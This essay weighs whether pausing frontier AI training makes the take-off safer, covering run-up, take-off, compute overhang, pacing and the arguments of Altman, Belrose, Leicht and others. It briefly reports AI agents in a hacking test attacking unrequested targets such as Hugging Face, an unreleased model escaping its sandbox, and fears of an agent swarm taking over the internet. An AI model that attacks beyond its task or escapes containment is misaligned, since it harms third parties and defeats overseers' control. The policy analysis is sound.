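# Short or Long Run-up: Would Pausing Frontier AI Training Make the Take-off Safer?

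## What run-up, take-off and overhang mean

Researchers, AI companies and governments disagree about whether slowing the development of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, would make them safer. Most of the disagreement is about whether a company that has the world's best model, and the chips to train a better one, should start training now or wait a year.

If the leading developer waits a year, its staff can spend that time learning how the present model behaves, correcting its faults and guarding it against theft. But chips and better algorithms may keep accumulating, making the next model a much bigger step up than it would have been. A less careful rival may also take the lead. Many people on both sides accept that very capable AI could escape human control or do catastrophic harm in the wrong hands, but they disagree about how the pause would affect that danger.

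### Two stretches of time

The run-up is the time from now until AI systems can do most AI research themselves. Most writers call it "timelines", so a person with "short timelines" expects a short run-up. The take-off is the time from that point until AI is far more capable than people at nearly everything. Counting from December 2026, if AI systems could do most AI research by December 2028 and were far more capable than people by December 2030, the run-up and the take-off would each last two years.

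Take-off estimates are hard to compare because authors put the markers in different places. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses two milestones from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The first is an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so automates their work completely, and the later one is an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Tom Davidson, who models take-off speeds, started counting much earlier, at AI that can do 20% of all jobs by economic value. He expected about three years from there to 100%, and clearly superhuman AI within another year, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*.

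A take-off can be smooth or jumpy. In a smooth (or "continuous") take-off, each model is only a little better than the one before, while in a jumpy one, a single new model is much better than the last. A smooth take-off can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely.

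People expect a fast take-off mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models, which do the same in turn. Davidson gave a toy example in a talk at the AI company Anthropic in September 2023. One AI worker takes three months to write three research papers, and the ideas in them double its efficiency, so that the same chips now run two copies. The next doubling is harder and takes four papers, but two copies write those in two months, so progress speeds up. If the second doubling had taken eight papers, it would have lasted four months and progress would have slowed. Progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice the effort of the one before, and slows if it takes more. Davidson's evidence, from image-recognition algorithms, very slightly favoured acceleration, but he warned that it was noisy and might not carry over. Progress could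 also be held back because new models take months to train and experiments need computing power as well as clever researchers. He thought the need for computing power was the strongest objection. He still considered it a real possibility that software would improve ten times faster than it did in 2023, making ten years of gains in one year.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a spectrum of self-improvement in a passage that Lifland quotes. At the mundane end, companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data. At the far end, a model would build its successor, and that successor the next, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that AI could not yet do this but might be able to soon. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had reported that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about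 the summer, chiefly because it was playing a growing part in building the next generation. If he is right, little of the run-up remains.

The critical period is when models are capable enough for researchers to learn about dangerous systems by studying them, but can still be controlled. It can begin before the run-up ends and continue into the take-off. Researchers can learn from incidents in this period, such as one in summer 2026. During a test of hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe, and he feared that within 6–12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. In his view, researchers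 could learn little about such dangers from the models of 2023, and studying those models' risks was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

### What piles up, and what waiting costs

Developers improve models partly by training them with more computing power, or compute, and partly by finding algorithms that get more out of it. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it, in the simplest version by multiplying the two. Davidson cited estimates by the research group Epoch that training compute for the most powerful models was growing about fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency about 2.5-fold (0.4 orders of magnitude). By these estimates, effective compute was growing roughly tenfold a year. This figure leaves out improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it tools, which Davidson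 thought might matter as much as the better training algorithms.

An overhang is capability that developers could gain quickly because chips, money or better algorithms have piled up unused. Suppose a law forbids larger training runs for a year while the stock of chips and ideas keeps growing at the rates Davidson cited. The first run after the ban could then use ten times the effective compute of the last run before it. Without the law, developers might have reached that level in three or four smaller steps, with a new model to study at each. People disagree widely about whether the stock would keep growing during a pause.

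A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of another, measured in months of progress at normal speed. A company with a three-month lead can pause for three months before a rival that keeps going catches up. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months. On those figures, a company that pauses alone for a year will usually lose first place well before the year ends.

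The safety cost is the speed, money or capability that a developer gives up to make a system safer. Many authors call it the alignment tax, where alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. When Anthropic delayed a training run in late 2026, it also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Whatever those employees would have added to the next model is part of the safety cost. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down for safety puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

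### Four combinations

A long or short run-up can come before a slow or fast take-off.

| | Slow take-off | Fast take-off |
|---|---|---|
| Long run-up | Years to prepare, then years of work with very capable systems | Years to prepare, mostly with weaker models, then months or weeks to react |
| Short run-up | Little time to prepare, then years of work with very capable systems | Little time before the take-off or during it |

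If we could choose any cell, the best would be a long run-up with a slow take-off. It allows as much time with very capable systems as a short run-up with a slow take-off, and adds years beforehand in which governments can build regulators and universities can train researchers. With either run-up, a slow take-off lets researchers experiment on the systems they actually worry about and gives lawmakers, who tend to act after something has happened, time to respond. And if each model is only slightly better than the last, developers can use the older one, whose behaviour they know, to help check the newer one.

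Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, thought a slow take-off could lead people to do perhaps hundreds of times as much work on securing a good outcome as they had done before it. They also noted that it would give competitors time to catch up, which is a drawback even in the best cell of the table, and they weren't sure whether a world with many powerful developers would be better overall.

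The dispute is about whether anyone can choose the run-up and the take-off separately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a 2023 strategy statement that many at the company thought a short run-up with a slow take-off was the safest combination, partly because less compute would be unused. On that view, a longer run-up tends to make the take-off faster. The opposing view is that the speed of the take-off depends mostly on the technology, so a company that hurries shortens the run-up, perhaps without slowing the take-off.

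Suppose waiting adds *a* months to the run-up and removes *b* months from the take-off, and one month of take-off is worth *v* months of run-up for safety. Waiting then helps if *a* > *v* × *b*. For example, a 12-month wait that removes 3 months of take-off helps if *v* is less than 4. Someone who expects no overhang sets *b* at zero and will always prefer to wait. Someone who thinks nearly all the useful safety work will happen during the take-off sets *v* very high and will refuse to lose even a few weeks of it. The formula leaves out rivals. It also treats every month of run-up as equal, although researchers should learn much more from a month added during the critical period than they would have from one added in 2023.

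### Stopping alone, stopping together and slowing down

A pause is a halt to training more capable frontier models, and the objections to it depend on who halts. If one company stops alone, its rivals can catch up and may be less careful. Overhang matters much less in this case, because other developers keep training and the frontier still advances in steps. Some people think a company should stop alone anyway. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argued in August 2026 that the situation was so dangerous that nobody at a frontier company could rationally continue capabilities research, and that each person who stopped would make it easier for others to stop. Mowshowitz did not yet agree, but he was much less confident in his disagreement than he had been two weeks earlier.

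In an industry pause, all the frontier developers in one country or group of allies stop training together. They no longer have to fear competition from each other, but they still have to fear it from foreign developers. The companies may also need their governments' help to arrange the pause, since Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination between them are legally challenging.

An international pause would also deal with foreign rivals, provided that everyone complied and could check that the others did. Overhang is most serious in this case, because no developer would be using up the stock of unused chips and ideas. Enforcement is the other worry. When Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training at a conference in November 2026, the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state", as Constantin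 (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel*. One kind of pause can also follow another. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard for an international deal. Under this plan, if China proved determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

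Pacing means slowing the growth of frontier capability without stopping it. Amodei describes it as making sure that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm the result. Because new models keep arriving under pacing, less overhang should build up between them than during a pause. Pacing also gives less time than a pause, and Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks it gives far too little. He pictures a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who ought to stop the car. He first likened Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50, but after reading the details in November he changed the figure to 85.

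### The letter of March 2023

The idea of a pause reached a wide public through an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so signatories (Kahn, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, 2023), and the total later passed 31,000.

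The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) already outlined several of the present arguments. The institute answered the concern about rivals by saying that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It also conceded that the new regulators and tracking systems it hoped for would take longer than six months to set up, so the pause could at best have started that work. It suggested defining "more powerful than GPT-4" by a threshold on training compute. Algorithms can keep improving under such a limit, which is one way an overhang forms.

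No leading developer paused. Amodei thinks they were right not to, because in 2023 nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. In September 2025 the institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely, and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed the call.

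By December 2026, the companies were arguing for restraint. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier developers had asked for the tools to slow down. OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wanted to slow down but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Hendrycks, Häggström and Lifland want frontier development to stop, at least for a time, and much of the disagreement is now about how much to slow development.

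## The argument that moving fast now makes the take-off slower

In February 2023 Sam Altman published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's plan for reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than people. He preferred a short run-up and a slow take-off, partly because less compute would sit unused and partly because developers would find it easier to coordinate. Much of the rest explains why he wanted a slow take-off. OpenAI would release stronger systems one after another and learn from how people used them, so that nobody would have only "one shot to get it right". Altman added that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

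*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), a post on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers argue with each other, expanded that sentence into a full argument. Its two authors did not work at OpenAI and had no contact with its leaders. They wanted to write something that Altman would recognise as his own reasoning. Neither fully accepted the conclusion, but they found the case stronger than they had expected. It has four premises:

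1. A slow, continuous take-off is safer than a fast one with jumps.
2. A slow, continuous take-off is more likely if powerful AI comes soon.
3. Time during the take-off is worth more than time before it, so it makes sense to give up some run-up for a longer take-off.
4. People can get safely through a short run-up and a slow take-off.

If all four are true, the leading company should use up whatever spare compute it can find, even though this brings powerful AI closer. Releasing a strong model may also be safer than holding it back, because a rival will probably release a similar one a little later, and the public will then face a bigger jump.

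Few people in the dispute reject premise 1. The authors thought the main drawback of a slow take-off was that it gives competitors time to catch up, and that a short run-up would partly make up for this. They reasoned that after a short run-up the leaders would probably still be the Western companies that led in 2023, which might find it easier to agree on safety than whoever replaced them.

### Few developers and little spare compute

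Premise 2 rests partly on how easily developers could coordinate. In 2023 a handful of Western companies led frontier AI development. Most of them openly took the risks seriously, and training needed so many chips that everyone could see who was doing it. Proponents of the argument thought these conditions might get worse. Profits could attract more companies, employees could leave to found their own, Chinese developers could catch up, and the newcomers might be less careful. If developers would one day have to agree to go slowly, it would be better to do so while there were few of them.

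Some of this still holds. In *Press Play To Continue* (March 2026), Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, wrote that several private companies were at the frontier, that liberal democracies still controlled most of the supply chain, and that nobody could build AGI without large, easily tracked infrastructure. But if Amodei is right about how far behind Chinese developers are, an agreement among American companies alone could rarely last more than 6–12 months.

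The authors' guess about caution has held up less well. No leading developer paused when the Future of Life Institute asked for it in 2023, but by late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily delayed training. The companies became more willing to slow down as their models became more alarming. The authors had noted in a footnote that later developers might be more careful if awareness of the risks grew dramatically. Slower progress would also have produced the alarming models, only later, so someone who favours a short run-up can't argue that they required fast progress.

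Hurrying can also damage coordination directly. A commenter on *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2023 statement, was willing to believe that a short run-up could help developers coordinate, but thought OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had both shortened the run-up and intensified the race.

The other argument for premise 2 concerns compute. The authors thought it plausible that the overhang was small in 2023 and would grow, whether through better chips, a rush of investment or a moratorium on large training runs. Leicht believes it is still small. He argues that developers have made each technical breakthrough about as early as the available chips allowed, so a shortage of hardware keeps holding them back. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a review of the state of AI in the second quarter, also describes a change from spare compute to a shortage.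 Its author recalls that the World Wide Web became a household name almost at once because the computers and modems were already in place, which illustrates an overhang.

A shortage now does not show that a short run-up is better. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that companies could still greatly increase their use of compute over the next few years. If powerful AI arrived before they had done so, they could scale it up quickly afterwards, and the overhang would be large because the run-up was short. Someone else suggested that Altman was thinking of a halt. If everyone stopped work for ten years, chips might improve so much that AGI could run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

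Developers who keep working during those ten years use new chips as they arrive, so little unused compute builds up. The compute argument is therefore a reason not to pause, but a much weaker reason to speed up.

### Trading early months for late ones

Moving fast now shortens the run-up. People who made this argument thought a slower take-off was worth the lost time because they expected safety researchers and lawmakers to do most of their useful work during the take-off, when very powerful systems would exist. They also expected the public to need that time to get used to AI and learn to resist its bad effects.

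One commenter on the post guessed that a pause would add six months of run-up but shorten the take-off by three months. By the formula given earlier, the pause would then help only if a month of take-off was worth less than two months of run-up. Another commenter guessed that time during take-off is ten times as valuable for alignment research as earlier time. At that ratio, losing three months of take-off would be as bad as losing thirty months of run-up. Both numbers are guesses, and different guesses could easily reverse the answer.

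The authors said they understood premise 4 least, because it depends on how hard alignment is and neither of them had technical expertise. They had two main reasons for hope. Developers might discover a dangerous capability in testing and slow down together before releasing anything truly dangerous. They could also use each generation of models to help align the next, if people find alignment research easier to check than to do. One commenter doubted that people could keep checking it once the models were smarter than people.

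Events in the summer of 2026 tested part of this argument. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It had found signs of a dangerous capability before release and slowed down, much as the argument's proponents hoped. But slowing down before release does not protect against a model that does damage during testing, and Heath also reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which a company runs a model it does not yet trust.

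### Why stopping might be worse than carrying on

*AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), by the AI researcher Nora Belrose, makes a related case against pauses. Belrose thought nearly all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from a fast take-off, and that the take-off would be slow if nobody interfered. Each additional unit of training compute improves models less than the last. Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in language models also turned out to grow gradually when researchers measured them better.

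Belrose argued that a pause could spoil this because most proposals would stop the training of models but leave chip research alone. Governments would find chips much harder to restrict because they have so many other uses. She expected the computing power a given sum buys to keep doubling every 2.5 years, growing 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. When the pause ended, developers could use the whole improvement at once. Lifting the pause gradually would help, but she doubted that governments would manage it. The pressure to lift it quickly would grow as countries outside the pause caught up.

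On Belrose's figures, chips would become only about a third better value during a one-year pause. Her hardware argument is therefore strong against a ten-year pause but weak against a six-week one, unless money and better algorithms also accumulate. It also assumes that developers are free to use everything they have as soon as the pause ends, whereas the 2023 open letter called for shared safety rules to be in place by then. Her claim is also narrower than Altman's. If the take-off will be slow by default, developers can keep it slow by avoiding a long pause, without needing to hurry.

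Leicht objected that stopping would give up a fortunate combination of little overhang, several competing companies and democratic control of the supply chain. He was writing just after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data-centre construction. He argued that such a halt would crash the AI market, and he saw no reason to expect the same combination when development started again. Governments might run the next attempt themselves, or autocracies might lead it.

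*Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that Leicht treats a pause as swapping this future for a random one, when its purpose is to buy time to improve this one. Its author also expects the race to end in extinction whoever is ahead, and so sees little value in who controls the supply chain. Leicht conceded that his essay had not developed the point well. He thought a pause would substantially harm AI companies and divert some of their chips to other uses. But everyone would know that powerful AI was feasible, and determined developers would look for other ways to build it, perhaps ones that regulators could not easily see.

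Leicht's prediction is hard to reconcile with Belrose's, because the jump she predicts requires chips to keep improving throughout the pause, while he expects a pause to ruin the market that pays for them. If he is right, a pause might leave a smaller overhang than she fears, but worse developers.

Leicht also doubts that legislators would pass the kind of pause that safety advocates want. The coalition behind it includes people worried about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies, and most of these groups have more political weight than people worried about catastrophe. With elections coming, Congress would be tempted to pass a domestic moratorium first and leave the treaty for later, and development would move abroad. The reply predicts that national security officials would oppose a purely American pause, and that the president would veto it or seek an international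 one. Leicht answers that this assumes officials could delay a popular law for months or years but could not or would not kill it. The reply objects that his own forecast similarly assumes people worried about extinction could popularise a pause but not shape it.

Leicht would prefer transparency rules, then independent audits, then narrow laws to fix the problems the audits find. The reply is that this plan doesn't cover what should happen if an audit finds that a system is too dangerous to continue with. That is a serious gap, because a government in that position would want a pause and would have done nothing to prepare for one.

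### Who sets the speed of the take-off

A commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* wrote, "You can't just choose 'slow takeoff'." One of its authors agreed that nobody can straightforwardly choose it.

The objection shows that premise 2 could mean either that the early arrival of powerful AI is evidence of a slow take-off or that hurrying causes one. Powerful AI that arrives soon may be a sign that steady scaling works, and therefore that the take-off will be slow, but it doesn't follow that hurrying would slow it. Similarly, people with umbrellas are more likely to get rained on, but leaving an umbrella at home doesn't prevent rain. A company that hurries for the sake of safety is relying on the hurry itself to slow the take-off.

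Surprisingly, the same commenter favoured accelerating, after imagining two possible worlds. In one, the technology makes the take-off fast and alignment is hard, so humanity's chance of survival is 0% if companies accelerate and 1% if they hold back. In the other, overhang matters a great deal and alignment is only tricky, so accelerating raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, accelerating gives a 25% chance of survival and holding back gives 3%. This result assumes that holding back barely helps in the first world. If it gave a 50% chance of survival there, the overall chance would be 27.5% with holding back and 25% with accelerating.

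Even if moving fast now uses up an overhang, the benefit may be small. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* argues that progress will speed up far more when AI takes over research from people than it would from any stock of unused chips. If so, moving fast now would add very little time to the take-off and might make the run-up much shorter.

Altman's own plans raised another doubt. In February 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that he was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024) noted that 1% of this sum would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. A year earlier Altman had wanted a short run-up because it would leave less spare compute, but now he was trying to greatly increase the supply. A commenter on the piece quoted Mowshowitz,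 who wrote that "the entire justification for OpenAI's strategy is invalidated by this move".

One defender suggested that making its own chips would give OpenAI a bigger lead, and so more control at the decisive moments. Another commenter replied that the plan seemed to be for many factories around the world, which would make AI development less centralised. A third thought Altman might believe that faster AI is good for people alive today, which may be true but has nothing to do with overhang. A better defence is that chips don't pile up if developers use them as soon as they leave the factory. But if the take-off would be slow because compute is scarce, more factories would still speed it up.

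Altman's inconsistency gives outsiders a reason to be suspicious of the argument but doesn't refute it. A company that sincerely feared an overhang would probably not try to multiply the world's supply of chips. Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, had already compared OpenAI to an oil company that keeps pumping while promising to do an amazing job on climate change at some indefinite future date.

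### What OpenAI holds now

By September 2026, senior people at OpenAI were arguing for slower development. *'No one is prepared for the consequences'* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the company's chief scientist thought AI development needed to slow down. Altman also supported pacing. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), he accepted that giving more attention to safety would have a downside, but thought it was worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies. He also said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation, as Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

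When OpenAI proposed its limits on superintelligence on 30 November, it added a second principle that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. In a statement quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Altman said the limits could rise as human abilities and confidence in safety measures grew. Stephen Downes, who writes a newsletter on learning and technology, thought this was a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. How much the limits restrict developers depends largely on who decides when to raise them.

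The change since 2023 is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI already expected then that developers would need to slow down "at critical junctures". It also suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models. Anyone who wants a short run-up and a slow take-off will want to move fast at first and slow down later, which means slowing down now if the take-off is close.

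OpenAI is still trying to finish the run-up, however. In September, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed the company's main goals, beginning with an automated AI researcher that would help it work on alignment. Such a system could end the run-up. OpenAI also hopes to keep people involved as AI improves itself, and it now relies on safeguards and shared limits to keep the take-off slow.

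### Which premises the conclusion needs

A person can reject premise 4 and still prefer a short run-up to a long one, as a patient may choose the less dangerous of two operations. But the patient would also want to know what happens without an operation. Likewise, if neither run-up is safe, the case for a short one does not rebut the proposal to halt development until researchers understand alignment much better.

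How strong premise 3 must be depends on how many months hurrying adds to the take-off for each month it removes from the run-up. If it adds as many as it removes, a month of take-off only has to be worth slightly more than a month of run-up. If it adds fewer, each added month must be worth proportionally more.

The argument needs premise 2 to be true in the causal sense, meaning that hurrying must itself slow the take-off. If it doesn't, a short run-up only loses time. Coordination is weak support for the premise, because the companies are more willing to slow down in 2026 than they were in 2023. The leading companies are still few and mostly American, which is a reason for them to reach an agreement soon, but they can do that without training anything faster.

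The argument therefore depends mostly on overhang. It works only if unused capability builds up during a wait, if that buildup matters even alongside the acceleration from AI doing its own research, and if there is no easier way to prevent the resulting jump than moving fast now. If governments could slow the growth of chip supply along with training, or make developers use the accumulated chips gradually afterwards, they could have the longer run-up without the jump.

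## Whether a pause stores up a later jump

Training compute is the amount of money a developer spends multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys. Multiplying that by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. Whether a pause stores up a later jump depends on which of these three factors keep growing unused during the pause, and on how quickly developers can use that growth afterwards.

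### What keeps growing

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Part of this growth comes from better chips. Epoch AI calculates that AI chips' performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The rest of the growth, a little over threefold a year, comes mostly from higher spending.

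The rate for algorithms is much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. These figures include the effect of better training data as well as better algorithms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates an even higher rate for matching a capability level that an earlier model has already reached. If tenfold is right, effective compute is growing about fiftyfold a year, five times as fast as on the older figures Davidson cited.

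Which of these factors go on growing depends on who stops and what they stop doing.

| Who stops what | Money | Computing power per dollar | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company stops training | Rivals keep spending | Keeps growing | Rivals keep improving and using them |
| All developers stop making training runs larger | Builds up, or pays for serving customers | Keeps growing | Keep improving, and developers use them in runs below the limit |
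| All developers stop capabilities research | Some investors leave | Keeps growing, perhaps more slowly | Improve very little |
| Chipmakers stop as well | Buys few new chips | Hardly grows | Improve very little |

A limit on the size of training runs mostly doesn't store up better algorithms, because developers can use them straight away in smaller runs, so models keep improving during the pause. Chips, money and any methods that only help in larger runs do accumulate until the pause ends.

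A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a LessWrong post, estimated that after a three-year pause chips would be 64 times better value, algorithms 64 times more efficient and budgets 8 times larger. Together, these would make the next training run effectively about 32,000 times larger. But at the rate Epoch AI measured, chips would be only 3.3 times better value after three years. If developers had also been using the better algorithms all along, the remaining jump from chips and budgets would be about 26-fold. That is still large, but less than the 125-fold increase that fivefold annual growth in training compute would have produced over the same three years.

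### Three one-year pauses

An example shows why the timing of a pause matters. Suppose capability, measured in effective compute, normally grows by one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) a year. The critical period is the last order of magnitude before AI becomes too dangerous to control, so it normally lasts 12 months. Suppose also that half of the growth missed during a one-year pause builds up anyway, and developers release all of it on the day the pause ends.

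If such a pause happens years before the critical period, developers lose twelve months of growth and then regain six months' worth. Dangerous AI arrives six months late, and the critical period still lasts a full year.

If the pause comes just before the critical period, the jump carries developers through the first half of it, leaving six months of normal growth. Dangerous AI again arrives six months late, but researchers get only six months in the critical period instead of twelve.

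If the pause comes halfway through the period, researchers have already had six months and get twelve more with existing models. But when the pause ends, developers go straight to the dangerous level, with no model in between.

| Start of the pause | Delay | Length of the critical period | What developers jump over |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | None | 12 months | Nothing |
| Years before the critical period | 6 months | 12 months | Models well short of the critical period |
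| Just before it | 6 months | 6 months | The first half of the period |
| Halfway through it | 6 months | 18 months | The second half of the period |

The pause just before the critical period adds twelve months of earlier time and removes six months of critical time. By the formula given earlier, it does harm if a critical month is worth more than two earlier ones. In practice it would probably be better than it looks in the table, because researchers would spend the pause working with models only slightly below the line, and they should learn nearly as much from those as from models slightly above it.

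The halfway pause gives the most time with informative models but has the worst ending. Safeguards that worked on the mid-period model would then have to work on one with about three times the effective compute, without having been tested on any model in between.

Releasing the backlog more slowly would help. Suppose developers scaled up at twice the normal speed after the pause until they had used up the backlog. A critical period that began right after the pause would still last six months, but with no jump. If the pause came halfway through the period, the second half would take three months, and dangerous AI would arrive nine months late instead of six.

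The share of missed growth that builds up during a pause matters just as much. If none builds up, each of these pauses delays dangerous AI by a full year and causes no jump. If all of it builds up, a pause just before the critical period does not delay dangerous AI, and developers skip the whole period.

### Catching up or carrying on

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman compared two extremes. A developer that resumes training could catch up with where it would have been without the pause, or it could continue at the old rate from where it stopped. He thought the truth was somewhere in between but didn't know where. One way to think about it is to ask how much weaker than GPT-4 a model of the same size would have been if trained in 2018. Another is to ask whether a developer could skip several model sizes today without wasting most of the extra compute.

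Stein-Perlman gave several reasons to doubt that AI progress would fully catch up after a pause. Developers learn by doing, so a very large training run goes better if they did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. A pause would interrupt this learning, as well as the further progress that comes when better models speed up research, bring in revenue, attract investors and staff, and generate useful data.

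The interruption should matter more now than when he wrote, because AI does more of the research. A developer that cannot train a better model also goes without a better research assistant. But its existing models can work on algorithms throughout the pause, unless the rules forbid that too.

Whether a pause stores up a later jump also determines how much of its lead a company loses by pausing alone. If the company catches up fully when it resumes, it will soon be as far ahead as before, although rivals could do damage in the meantime. If it carries on from where it stopped, it has lost time but there is no jump. Stein-Perlman noted this connection. It is a problem for anyone who objects both that a company's pause would cause a jump and that the company would lose its lead, because the larger the jump, the less of its lead the company loses.

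Compute growth during a pause could also lead to faster progress afterwards instead of a jump. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a lab whose compute doubles every six months whether or not it is training. In the model, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. After a one-year pause, the lab has four times as much compute, so it progresses twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without the pause.

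Applying these assumptions to the example above gives similar numbers for a pause just before the critical period. The period shrinks from 12 months to about 7, and dangerous AI arrives about 7 months late. The early pause works less well, because the lab still has the extra chips and keeps catching up to its old schedule. If two years of normal progress lie between the pause and the critical period, the pause delays dangerous AI by only about two months, and the period shrinks to about 10 months. An early pause therefore causes a lasting delay only if it slows the growth of chips, or if something other than chips limits progress.

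The historical evidence is inconclusive. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* examines the world's navies between 1865 and 2011, including the interwar years, when treaties limited large warship construction. Total tonnage seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps for Italy, but not for any other great power. Stein-Perlman doubted that a really good analogue exists, since it would need something that behaves like training compute and an outside force that temporarily stops it.

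A pause also has to end suddenly to cause a jump. If governments keep a limit in place and nobody can evade it, unused chips are harmless. But the law may expire, a court may strike it down, or a foreign breakthrough may frighten a government into repealing it. Stein-Perlman therefore preferred a limit that rises gradually, or audits of large training runs, to a limit that ends on a set date.

### Whether spending has peaked

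Lukas Gloor's *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance* (2023) pointed out that the case for using up the overhang depends on when powerful AI arrives. Developers now spend more on each generation of models. Eventually they will reach the most they are willing to spend, and training runs will then grow mainly as chips get cheaper, with economic growth adding a little.

If powerful AI arrives after spending has peaked, developers will have no large reserve of money left to spend on scaling up, so the take-off may be slower. If it arrives while spending is still rising, hurrying mainly shortens the run-up, because developers can still scale up afterwards, as a commenter on Altman's plan argued.

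Spending has not peaked. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, in November 2026 Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives reason to expect a slowdown within a few years. Anthropic and OpenAI together had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock only triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the whole industry, whose investment in chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require that investment to more than double every year, which would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated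 the economy.

If Amodei is right that AI may soon be able to build its successors, it will do so while spending is still rising. By Gloor's reasoning, that removes most of the benefit of hurrying. It also means there is a large overhang even without a pause, and a short pause would only add to it.

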